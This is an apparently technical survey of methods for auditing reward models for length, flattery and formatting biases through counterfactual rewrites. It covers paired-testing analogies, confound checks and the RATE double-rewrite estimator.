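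*Field Experiments on Discrimination* (Bertrand and Duflo, 2016) describes a study in which 38 testers bargained for 306 cars at Chicago dealerships. To make the testers comparable, the researchers chose people of average attractiveness, gave them all the same bargaining script and picked at random who would go first. The testers could still differ in gestures the script didn't cover, and an instruction to "change nothing else" similarly leaves some of the wording in a paired response open.

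Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The economist John Yinger has argued that unmatched traits are unlikely to be an important source of bias in housing audits. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, note that housing agents usually ask customers about few traits, and that accounting for testers' actual characteristics made little difference to the results of the 2000 national study. This argument is weaker for reward models because they process every word of both responses.

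Heckman and Siegelman also objected to what testers knew. In audits by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, trainers told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". The manual for the 1989 national housing study began by thanking testers for helping with a study of housing discrimination. In a blind housing audit, testers learn only that they are helping to study how agents market housing, and they don't know they have a partner.

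The organisers of the national studies had two reasons for not blinding testers to the purpose. They trained testers of different races together so that everyone received the same instructions, and the testers would have guessed the purpose from the mix of people in the room. Testers also needed to be ready for hostility. One estate agent saw an African American tester get out of a car, jumped into his own and drove off.

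### Blinding a rewriter

Telling the rewriter which bias the auditor suspects can produce the expected result, just as a tester's expectation of discrimination can in a job audit. If the auditor says that the reward model may favour empty verbosity, the rewriter may write unusually empty padding, or make the long version especially impressive so that it scores higher. Replacing testers with written applications removed this influence from job audits, and making the edits with fixed phrases and formatting rules removes it from audits of reward models.

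A language model or human editor must be told what to change, so complete blinding is impossible. But the auditor can withhold the original's score, the expected direction of the effect and the fact that a reward model will score the result. Wang and colleagues come close to this with a rewriting prompt that names the feature and requests a minimal edit, without mentioning bias or reward models. In *RewardExplainer*, the model that selects the phrases to edit receives both scores and is told that the behaviour may explain the higher one. The model that then makes the edit receives no scores, but it works from phrases that the first model chose with access to them.

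The wording of the request can also reveal the hypothesis. "Open with one sentence praising the question" describes an edit, whereas "make this sycophantic" may lead the rewriter to make the answer worse in other ways too. Adding requests for features that aren't under test hides the purpose further. Sending each request separately also avoids the housing trainers' problem, because the rewriter never sees the rest of the design.

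### Telling the rewriter where to edit

He and colleagues tested whether more guidance produces cleaner edits. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, edit 50 response pairs in three ways. For the random edit, it made a change without being told which behaviour was under test. For the direct rewrite, it was asked to add or remove the behaviour. For the evidence-guided rewrite, a model first quoted short phrases that showed the behaviour, and GPT-5-mini was then asked to centre its edit on those phrases. Two language models rated each result from 1 (failed or substantially altered) to 10 (a minimal edit that changed the target and preserved the rest).

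| Type of edit | Adding, rated by GPT-5-mini | Adding, rated by GPT-4.1-mini | Removing, rated by GPT-5-mini | Removing, rated by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |
| Direct | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |

Guidance made little difference when rewriters added a behaviour. It helped more when they removed one, raising the average by 1.35 points with one rater and 0.76 with the other. This may be because a rewriter can add a behaviour anywhere but must find every trace of it to remove it.

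Some of the improvement may come from easier cases, because the evidence-guided method discarded behaviours that did not clearly distinguish the two responses and the direct method did not. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of filtering and guidance. GPT-5-mini also rated its own edits. The random edits are a very weak baseline, since an edit made without knowing the target will rarely achieve it.

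High ratings don't guarantee that nothing else changed. Wang and colleagues used a similar ten-point scale that explicitly allows minor unnecessary changes at a score of 8 or 9, and most of their rewrites scored 9 or 10. An auditor still has to find out what those minor changes were and whether the reward model responds to them.

### Confirming that the edit reached the reward model

The first check is that the software applied each edit. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the errors in their own study of five safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour. They edited the test questions and measured how the scores of two language models changed. One edit was supposed to change the labels on multiple-choice options. When they compared the prompts produced by an older part of their code, the edit had left at most 1.8 percent of them unchanged. But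 the new scoring code built its own prompts, and on the two benchmarks affected, the edit had changed none of them. If they had not compared those prompts too, they could have concluded that the labels had no effect on the models' scores.

The researchers introduced another error while fixing this problem. The new code looked for two possible answers among a model's 50 most likely next tokens, usually found neither, and fell back on the same default. The measured effects of reformatting and rewording were exactly zero, and the researchers found the error only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

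They describe several other failures. A program that extracted answers from free text could read only 44 percent of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong. The same problem could affect any audit of an LLM judge that replies in prose. Another program treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct one, so an extreme preference for stereotypes appeared as 99 percent accuracy. Resampling originals and edits separately broke the pairing and made the margin of error unreliable. On a test of social bias, one model's scores did not change when the researchers swapped demographic groups. The model could have been fair, or it could have been guessing, since it got only 34 percent of the three-option questions right.

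Li and colleagues propose six checks, but two were not yet in place, so none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six. They also recommend publishing a log of every error, including how it was found and how much the fix changed the result.

The equivalent check for a reward model is to save the exact text it receives for each version and compare the two. If the model cuts off long inputs, for instance, a compliment added at the end of a long answer may never reach it. Many score differences of exactly zero are a warning sign. Li and colleagues also list edits that change more than intended as a possible failure, but did not encounter any in their study. Finding such edits requires reading the responses.

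### Checking the text

The auditor next checks that the edit changed the target feature. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, which was also one of their three rewriters, judge whether each of 17 features was present before and after editing. For 16 of them, it found the feature in more than 90 percent of the rewrites. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullet points, which it found in 77 percent of the rewrites and 30 percent of the originals. Because the two sets differed by only 48 percentage points, an audit comparing them would measure about half the effect of adding the feature to responses that all lacked it. The instruction to keep each response at roughly the same length may have made this edit harder.

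Next, the auditor tabulates what else changed:

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of words in each version | Lengthening that accompanies another edit |
| Share of tokens added, deleted or replaced | Rewrites that go well beyond the request |
| Readability and spelling errors | Polishing and corrections |
| Bold type, headings and list markers | Unrequested formatting |
| Claims added and claims lost | Changes in what the answer tells the reader |

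Software can fill in the first four rows. For the last row, a person or a language model lists the claims in each version and matches them. Averages alone can mislead. If half the rewrites gain 20 words and half lose 20, the average change is zero, although every pair differs in length.

These counts will miss changes in tone or confidence, so people who do not know the hypothesis should also compare a sample of pairs. They should see the two versions in random order, without labels or scores, and list every difference they notice. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. One model guessed the target feature from pairs of originals and rewrites, and another compared the guess with the actual feature. The two were essentially the same in the vast majority of cases. This confirms that the target feature was easy to notice, but the test could miss other changes, such as corrected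 spelling, because the model was asked to name only one feature.

After scoring, the auditor reads the pairs with the largest score differences in each direction and some random pairs. If the largest gains all come from answers in which the rewriter also fixed a factual error, the average difference is weak evidence about the target feature. The random pairs show whether such corrections are common or confined to the extremes.

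### When rewrites fail

Deleting the rewrites that fail these checks can bias the estimated effect, because rewriters don't fail at random. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses are simple and 40 are technical, and that a feature raises the score of the simple ones by 0.2 points and the technical ones by 1.0. The average effect is 0.52. If the rewriter fails on 3 simple responses and 20 technical ones, the average over the remaining 77 pairs is 0.41. Even if every remaining pair is perfect, they cover an easier set of responses than the one the auditor set out to study.

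Strict filters can remove most of a sample. To train reward models to resist biases, He and colleagues took 500 response pairs for each bias and had GPT-4o edit the worse response to include it. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o, in a separate request, found the bias in the edited response but not in the better one, and still judged the better one superior. For a reward model with six suspected biases, 775 pairs passed this filter and a length limit, about a quarter of the 3,000 that six full samples would have provided. That is reasonable for training data, where the aim is to collect clear examples, but an auditor who kept only a quarter of the pairs could not claim that the results describe the original responses.

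Retrying a failed rewrite is better than dropping it. The auditor should write the rules for success before seeing any scores and ignore scores when applying them, since deleting pairs with surprising results would directly bias the average. If some failures remain, the auditor can report how many and compare their original responses with the rest on length, topic and score. Editing a random sample of the failures by hand gives a rough estimate of the effect on responses the rewriter could not handle.

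## What else changes when length, flattery or formatting is edited

Length, flattery and formatting often appear together in ordinary answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. One opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs, puts key phrases in bold and mentions a made-up "autumn hormone". The other correctly explains in two sentences that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer slightly higher, at −3.031 against −3.047. The researchers attribute this to the wrong answer's format, but we can't tell from this pair alone whether the bold type, the exclamation mark, the length or the invented detail made the difference.

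Shinoda and colleagues count a response's characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measure the share of its words that also occur in the prompt. These measurements show what changed, but the auditor needs extra versions that make the changes separately to find out which one moved the score.

### Length

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models and LLM judges for five biases: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They print an example pair for each, all answering a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. In the length example, a 10-word sentence becomes one of 41 words:

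| Original | Longer version | What changed besides length |
|---|---|---|
| "Regular exercise" | "consistent physical activity", with jogging and cycling as examples, for "at least 30 minutes daily" | Examples and a recommended amount |
| "improves cardiovascular health" | "may experience enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" | A hedge and technical vocabulary |
| "strengthens muscles" | "muscular fortification through resistance training" | Technical vocabulary and a particular kind of exercise |
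| "reduces stress" | "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress" | A claim about a hormone |

The longer version is more specific and harder to read. A reward model could score it higher because of the 30-minute figure or lower because of "muscular fortification". This pair is only an illustration, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their test pairs by having GPT-4o rewrite both versions, and those pairs may have fewer unintended differences.

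Sometimes the editing instruction itself asks for more than one change. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lengthened solutions to maths problems by asking a language model to add explanation, detail every step and include more context. A reward model may score these solutions higher because they show more of the working, which a teacher would also reward.

The number of words in a response is distinct from how they are used, even when no new information is added. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that score each step of a solution, attributes length bias partly to redundant phrasing and wordy transitions. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also treats length and verbosity as separate attributes, and defines verbosity as unnecessary detail or repetition.

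Four edited versions of each answer can separate most of these explanations. For the exercise answer, they might be:

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress. | 10 |
| Repetition | The original, then: Exercising regularly makes the heart healthier, the muscles stronger and stress lower. | 22 |
| Empty elaboration | The original, then: These benefits are important and can make a real difference in life. | 22 |
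| Relevant facts | The original, then: It also lowers blood pressure and the risk of type 2 diabetes. | 22 |
| Equal length, better content | Regular exercise lowers blood pressure, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress. | 10 |

Three hypothetical reward models score these versions differently. A model that counts words gives all three 22-word versions the same score, above both 10-word versions. A model that rewards information raises the score only for the added facts and for the 10-word version that mentions blood pressure. A model that rewards the appearance of substance raises the score for empty elaboration as well as for facts, but not for repetition. An auditor who tested only the version with added facts would find that all three models score the longer answer higher, and might conclude that they share a length bias.

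People need to check the last version in the table before it is scored. "Lowers blood pressure" is more specific than "improves cardiovascular health" but covers less, so some readers may not find it better.

Hedging and vocabulary each need their own small edits, or an audit can count one bias twice. Changing "improves" to "may improve" adds a hedge and only one word, and changing "strengthens muscles" to "fortifies musculature" makes the vocabulary harder without adding words. Bharadwaj and colleagues' length example also contains jargon, and their jargon example grows from 9 words to 15. They handled vagueness more carefully, instructing the rewriter to make the specific version about as long as the vague one.

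*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested LLM judges with a simpler set of contrasts. In 50 pairs, the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long but added no facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In another 25, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, so a good judge should prefer the longer. All five judges, including one that tended to prefer shorter answers in the first 50 pairs, chose the complete answer in at least 88 percent of the cut-off pairs. Preferring the longer answer in cut-off pairs is therefore weak evidence of length bias. Cutting can also leave an answer visibly unfinished, so an auditor should end the short version at a natural stopping point.

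### Kim, Oh and Lee's pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, separated content from length on a much larger scale. They treated every response as the product of its content and length, and built pairs by trying to change one while holding the other fixed. They wanted to train less biased reward models, but auditors can use the same kinds of pairs.

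The paper sorts responses into five bands by number of tokens and treats two responses in the same band as equally long. It treats two responses as having the same content if they convey the same meaning, even if their tone, redundancy or structure differs.

They began with 50,000 pairs of responses in which people or automated judges had preferred the longer one and the two fell into different bands. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote them in two ways:

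| What stays fixed | What changes | How the rewriter changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Length | Adds or removes filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences; paraphrases; changes the format |
| Length | Content | Removes details, elaborates, substitutes facts, or turns figurative expressions into literal ones and the reverse |

This produced about 945,000 rewritten pairs. Kim and colleagues use the content-fixed versions to test for what they call a *preference flip*. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response $A$ to a short response $B$. The rewriter makes $A'$, which conveys the content of $A$ at the length of $B$. If the reward model now prefers $B$ to $A'$, it seems to have preferred $A$ because of its extra length. The researchers make several versions of both responses and label the pair length-biased if more than half of the new comparisons reverse the ranking. By this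 rule, 47 percent of the pairs were length-biased for the model they tested.

A flip is evidence about length only if nothing else changed between $A$ and $A'$. In the examples in Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), the extended version of the paper, the edits to length also strengthened agreement, added enthusiasm and changed the formatting. The original response begins "You're right" and goes on to discuss a singer's albums. In the versions whose content was supposed to stay the same, this opening becomes "You're absolutely right" or "You're spot on!" One version turns the prose into a list, another calls the singer's long career "fascinating", and a third praises "his enduring influence and popularity".

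Most of this is consistent with the researchers' definition of content, which lets tone and structure vary. But an auditor who wants to distinguish length bias from a bias toward lists or agreement needs a stricter definition. The auditor could remove much of the problem by keeping only the methods that repeat sentences or add redundant phrases, and dropping format changes and combined edits.

The length bands are also too wide for an audit. The middle band runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so two responses can count as equally long even if one is twice the length of the other. The top band runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens. An auditor could instead require the two versions to be within about 5 percent of each other in length.

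For the length-fixed pairs, the auditor also has to establish which response has better content. Kim and colleagues train the reward model to prefer the original because they assume the rewrite is worse. That assumption is reasonable when the rewriter changes a correct fact, such as calling the singer's fourth album the fifth. But another rewrite in the same set adds the names of two hit songs, which some readers would prefer.

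Their check on meaning is weaker than it sounds. They trained a classifier to recognise whether two responses have the same content, labelling every content-fixed pair "same" and every length-fixed pair "different". They then used it to filter the same pairs it was trained on, and it removed less than 1 percent of the content-fixed pairs and about 1 percent of the length-fixed pairs. The classifier can learn to recognise which instruction GPT-4o-mini was following without learning to detect small changes in meaning. Human labels on a few hundred pairs would provide an independent check.

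### Flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophancy example starts with "Exercise provides multiple health benefits as shown by research". The flattering version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", calls the link between exercise and health "truly amazing" and describes the question as "insightful". It is also 15 words longer and omits the mention of research. If a reward model rejected it, the reason might be the flattery or the missing evidence.

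The paper defines this bias as excessive agreement with the user's framing, but the user in the example only asks a question, so the answer praises the user without endorsing any opinion. For the tests, the researchers generated 100 prompts that do express opinions, such as the suggestion that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They asked GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language. They told the rewriter to change nothing else when editing length and structure, but not when editing for this bias.

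Praise and agreement are easy to confuse. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement as adopting the user's position, and praise as evaluating the user or the user's contribution positively. It also classifies praise by whether it concerns the person, the process or the outcome, and finds that most excessive praise concerns the outcome. An audit that only adds "great question" would miss a reward model's tendency to give higher scores to exaggerated praise of a user's essay. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models can have the same overall sycophancy score but fail in different ways, and that some behaviour that resembles sycophancy is merely polite.

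Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that language models also represent praise and agreement separately. They compared a model's internal activity with and without each behaviour, and took the average difference as the direction for that behaviour. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to those for agreement, and shifting the model's activity along it increased praise while barely affecting agreement. They did not study reward models, but most reward models begin as language models, so one that rewards praise may not also reward agreement.

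### Crossing agreement with whether the user is right

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives some cue, the response shifts towards the user, and the shift makes the response worse. Agreeing with a correct user is not a fault, so an audit needs some users who are right and some who are wrong. In their data, Vennemeyer and colleagues varied whether the user's claim was correct independently of whether the response contained praise.

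For simple factual claims, an auditor can separate agreement from accuracy without editing a response at all. Suppose one user believes that sound travels faster in water than in air, which is true, and another believes the reverse. The auditor scores the same two answers, one true and one false, under both prompts. The scores below are invented:

| | True answer | False answer | True minus false |
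|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 3.0 (agrees) | 0.5 (disagrees) | 2.5 |
| User is wrong | 2.2 (disagrees) | 1.3 (agrees) | 0.9 |

Let $T$ be the points that a response gains from being true and $A$ the points that it gains from agreeing with the user. When the user is right, the true answer gains both. When the user is wrong, the true answer gains $T$ and the false one gains $A$. So

$$T + A = 2.5, \qquad T - A = 0.9,$$

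which gives $T = 1.7$ and $A = 0.8$. An auditor who tested only correct users would find that agreement came with 2.5 extra points, although accuracy accounts for 1.7 of them. Each subtraction stays within one prompt, so the undetermined constant in the scores cancels.

The calculation assumes that being true adds the same amount to a response's score in both rows. It may not, since correcting a mistaken user is arguably more useful than confirming what a correct user already believes. If the reward model scores corrections higher, the calculation will understate how much the model rewards agreement.

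The auditor completes the design by adding the same compliment to the beginning of all four answers, which gives eight scores for each fact. The auditor can then see whether the compliment raises every score equally or raises the scores for false agreement more than the others.

Grading longer, more natural answers requires a rule for what counts as agreement. Under the grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a polite transition such as "I understand why you might think that" is not sycophancy if the response goes on to correct the user. A response that tells a mistaken user "You are right" and then explains the mistake often counts as sycophancy, because the explicit agreement is misleading.

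### Compliments, warmth and extra words

A compliment also adds words, warmth and often an exclamation mark. The auditor can separate these by putting different openings before an unchanged answer:

| Opening | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Here is the answer in brief. | Six fairly neutral words |
| I am glad to help here. | Warmth |
| That is a really insightful question. | Praise |
| That is a really insightful question! | Praise and an exclamation mark |

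All four openings have six words. Comparing the neutral one with no opening shows the effect of adding words, and comparing the warm one with the neutral one shows the effect of warmth. The difference between the praising and warm openings shows whether the compliment has any further effect, and the difference between the last two rows shows the effect of the exclamation mark. The answer itself stays the same, so the edits can't remove a reference to research.

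An audit needs more than one compliment, for the same reasons it needs more than one version of any fixed phrase. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the adjectives and sentence structure of their praise. They also included expressions that look like praise but are not, such as "perfectly adequate", and treated "terribly effective" as praise despite its first word. Similar controls in an audit would show whether a reward model responds to particular words instead of to the compliment.

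When a rewriter adds flattery throughout an answer, matching the length exactly is harder. The auditor can then estimate what the preference would be at equal length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does this with a regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{len}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the reward model prefers one response to the other, and $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in their lengths in tokens. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0.4 and $\beta_1$ is 0.05. If flattery adds 12 tokens, the right-hand side equals 1.0, and the reward model prefers the flattering version 73 percent of the time. If the two responses are the same length, the right-hand side equals 0.4, and the reward model prefers the flattering version 60 percent of the time.

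This works only if the edits change length by different amounts. In one test in the same paper, the researchers swapped pronouns, which changed the length by the same amount in every pair, so they could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the pronoun. A six-word compliment has the same problem, so the neutral six-word opening is necessary. It is also hard to change only one thing. In 34 of the pronoun test's 240 pairs, switching to singular "they" also turned "was" into "were". The reward model ArmoRM preferred the gender-neutral version over the female one more often in those pairs than in the rest.

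### Formatting

The list example in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* changes far less than the other two. All three benefits of exercise stay in the same order, and the word count rises only from 11 to 12. But "improved mood" becomes "Mood elevation", and "include" becomes "are", which suggests that the list is complete. Adding a colon and numbers to the original sentence would have made it a list without changing any words.

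Turning an explanation into a list usually does more damage. A rewriter tends to shorten sentences into fragments and remove the words that connect them. Two levels of wording, each with and without list markers, separate these changes:

| | No list markers | List markers |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | Days shorten, so leaves lose chlorophyll. Yellow pigments then show because nothing hides them. | 1. Days shorten, so leaves lose chlorophyll. 2. Yellow pigments then show because nothing hides them. |
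| Fragments | Shorter days. Less chlorophyll. Visible yellow pigments. | 1. Shorter days. 2. Less chlorophyll. 3. Visible yellow pigments. |

Comparing across a row shows the effect of the markers, and comparing down a column shows the effect of shortening the sentences and removing "so" and "because", which leaves the answer without any explanation. A rewriter asked for "more structure" will often make both changes at once, moving from the top left to the bottom right, so the score difference combines their effects. If the rewriter also reorders the points, the auditor needs another version with the new order and no markers.

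The cleanest way to test the effect of formatting is to change only the markup and leave every word in place. One program adds list markers or bold type, and another strips all markup from both versions and confirms that the remaining text is identical. The markers still add characters and tokens, so the two inputs to the reward model will not be exactly the same length.

Bolding key terms can help a reader find the main point. To test whether the reward model responds to that help or just to the bold markers, the auditor can bold the same number of unimportant words in another version. If both versions' scores rise by the same amount, the model probably isn't using the emphasis to find the main point.

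Published tests also contain mixed pairs. For one benchmark, Liu and colleagues selected pairs in which the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that prefers the rejected responses may be biased towards length, formatting or both. Bharadwaj and colleagues give a test case in which the reward models preferred a vague answer and people preferred a specific one. The vague answer is organised under eight labels such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one is continuous prose, so a preference for structure could explain the result just as well as a preference for vagueness.

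In their appendix, the printed instruction for removing structure repeats the sycophancy instruction word for word, so it asks the rewriter to remove agreeable language instead. This may be a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, both versions in some structure pairs may have kept their lists.

The user may also want formatting. When Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled training data for list structure, they recorded whether each prompt explicitly or implicitly asked for a list. An auditor should do the same and analyse those prompts separately, because a list is part of a good answer to them. For other prompts, human preferences help show whether formatting makes the answer easier to read. On 30 of Soumik's pairs, two annotators chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The sample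 is small, but it gives some evidence of how much people share the judges' preference.

The table below gathers the likely confounds and the contrasts that address them.

| Feature | Likely off-target changes | Diagnostic | Design fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | New facts, specific figures, hedges, technical vocabulary, repetition | Match claims between versions; count hedges and rare words | Compare repetition, empty elaboration and relevant facts at one length; add a version of the original length with better content |
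| Flattery | Praise mixed with agreement, warmth, exclamation marks, extra words, lost evidence | Label praise and agreement separately; count words and exclamation marks; list lost claims | Cross praise with agreement and with whether the user is right; use neutral and warm openings of equal length |
| Formatting | New order, shorter sentences, missing connecting words, changed vocabulary | Remove the markup and compare the remaining text | Add markup by rule with the words fixed; test fragments with and without markers |

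## Rewriting twice to cancel the rewriter's side effects

In their Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), Reber and colleagues have the rewriter reverse its own edit, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites. This is meant to keep the rewriter's incidental changes out of the estimated effect. If both rewrites have corrected spelling, for example, the corrections should add about the same amount to each score.

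Nikolaos Ignatiadis suggested rewriting twice to check the quality of rewrites. If a rewriter changes the sentiment of a response and nothing else, changing the sentiment back should restore the original score. When the researchers tried this on conversations with an AI assistant, the distribution of ArmoRM's scores shifted, so the rewriter must have changed something else too.

### The procedure

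Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be the text that the rewriter returns when the auditor asks it to give response $y$ the feature ($w=1$) or take the feature away ($w=0$). Let $y(w)$ be the perfect version, which differs from $y$ in the feature alone. The error of a single rewrite is the difference between their scores:

$$\epsilon_w = r(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,w)) - r(x,y(w))$$

Nobody can calculate this error directly, because an auditor who had the perfect version wouldn't need the rewriter. RATE tries to cancel it instead. The auditor labels each response as having or lacking the feature, has the rewriter switch the feature, and then has it switch the feature back. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the auditor subtracts the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it. Averaging these differences gives estimates of the effects on responses that started with the feature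 (ATT) and without it (ATU):

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big[r\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - r\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big]$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big[r\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - r\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

The estimate for the whole dataset weights the two by the number of responses behind each:

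$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATU}}$$

None of these formulas uses the original's score. The original only supplies the text for the first rewrite and determines which average the pair belongs to.

One of the paper's examples tests whether a reward model favours film reviews that start with a vowel, which it has no good reason to do. The original review is full of typos:

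| Version | Opening | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalised vowels, but comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

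In another example, the rewriter changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and then to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the invented break-up, so any effect it has on the score should cancel. The rewrites scored −5.2 and −5.1, which shows that a single pair can still be slightly off.

Rewriting each text twice is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, which is roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite.

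### Why the errors cancel

The paper includes a theorem that gives conditions under which the method works. It divides the properties of a response into the target feature $W$, properties $Z$ that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and properties $\xi$ that it may change, such as spelling. The theorem then makes two assumptions:

1. **Side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** Whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature, the properties $\xi$ of its output follow the same distribution. It doesn't have to fix typos every time, provided that it is equally likely to fix them in both directions.
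2. **Side effects add to the reward without interacting with anything else.** The reward is the sum of one part, $f$, that depends on $W$ and $Z$ and another, $g$, that depends on $\xi$:

$$r(x,y) = f(x,W,Z) + g(x,\xi)$$

Take a response that has the feature. Write $\xi'$ for its changeable properties after the first rewrite, which removes the feature, and $\xi''$ for those after the second, which restores it. The expected score difference is

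$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,1,Z)+g(x,\xi'')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,0,Z)+g(x,\xi')\big] = f(x,1,Z)-f(x,0,Z)$$

Under the first assumption, $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, so their effects on the reward are equal on average and cancel. Under the second, the original response's typos do not change the feature's effect on the reward, so the remaining difference is also the feature's effect for the original response. The same argument works for responses that start without the feature.

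If the scores are also bounded and the auditor samples responses independently from a population that contains both kinds, all three estimates are correct on average. Their typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many responses halve it. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer. An auditor still has to check whether a particular rewriter and reward model come close to meeting them.

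The first assumption also requires the second rewrite to leave the text about as polished as the first did. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-written text, gives some reason to check this. It reports that language models made much larger changes when rewriting human text than when rewriting their own, with normalised edit distances of 0.602 and 0.348. A smaller second change is no problem if the typos are already gone. But if the first rewrite adds 0.5 points of polish and the second adds another 0.2, double rewriting overstates the effect by 0.2 for responses that started with the feature and understates it by 0.2 for the others. The errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are equally large, but the auditor would still report an asymmetry between them that doesn't exist. A third rewrite can reveal this drift, because it has the same feature value as the first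 and should get the same average score if there is no drift.

### Tests with planted correlations

To compare the methods where they knew the answer, Reber and colleagues extended the vowel example to a large set of film reviews, which they scored with FsfairX. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. Starting with a vowel should have had almost no true effect on the score, however many typos they added. As they added typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

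The rewriter didn't need to fix every typo for this to work. In one printed review, GPT-4o corrected the first sentence, which it had to rearrange anyway, but left the rest garbled, and the second rewrite kept those typos. ArmoRM scored the original 0.0520 and the two rewrites 0.0618 and 0.0620, so the single-rewrite difference is about −0.010 and the double-rewrite difference is almost zero.

Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which should respond to a review's sentiment and not its length. About 9,000 reviews were resampled to make length increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. Long reviews went from 50 to 100 percent of the positive reviews and from 50 to 0 percent of the negative ones. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite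 estimate did not drift. A single rewrite may therefore be good enough when its side effects hardly matter to the model under test.

Both tests have a true effect of about zero, so a method that always returned zero would have passed them. A third test used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. The researchers varied the correlation between the two ratings and expected helpfulness to raise the score by the same unknown amount each time. The naive estimate grew with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and double rewriting varied less. This is good evidence that correlations in the dataset have little effect on double rewriting's estimates, but it doesn't show that the method measures the size of a real effect correctly.

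### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues compared double rewriting with the naive method on leading reward models, including FsfairX, ArmoRM and a model from the company NCSOFT. They divided each effect by the spread of the scores to compare models with different scales. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. NCSOFT had designed its model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to the double-rewrite estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

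The researchers suggest from these results that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. Examples in their appendix also show that a single rewrite can exaggerate this bias. The appendix lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum. When each original is compared with its rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019 points. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer one scores higher five times, and its average lead falls to 0.002 points.

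The scrappy list about "ssd's" is one of the eight. Shortening the lengthened version reversed only a quarter of its gain in points. But the final version still explains that SSDs "come in smaller sizes than HDDs", which the original list did not. If the second rewrite keeps some of the added length, the comparison covers a smaller change in length than the auditor intended, and the estimated effect shrinks. Auditors should therefore report the word counts of both rewrites.

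However, *One Bias After Another* examined five high-quality reward models in 2026 and found that problems with length persisted. This is compatible with the suggestion if the naive method exaggerates a real bias. The two studies also lengthened answers differently. The later one asked for more explanation of maths solutions, while Reber and colleagues asked for a longer answer with nothing else changed.

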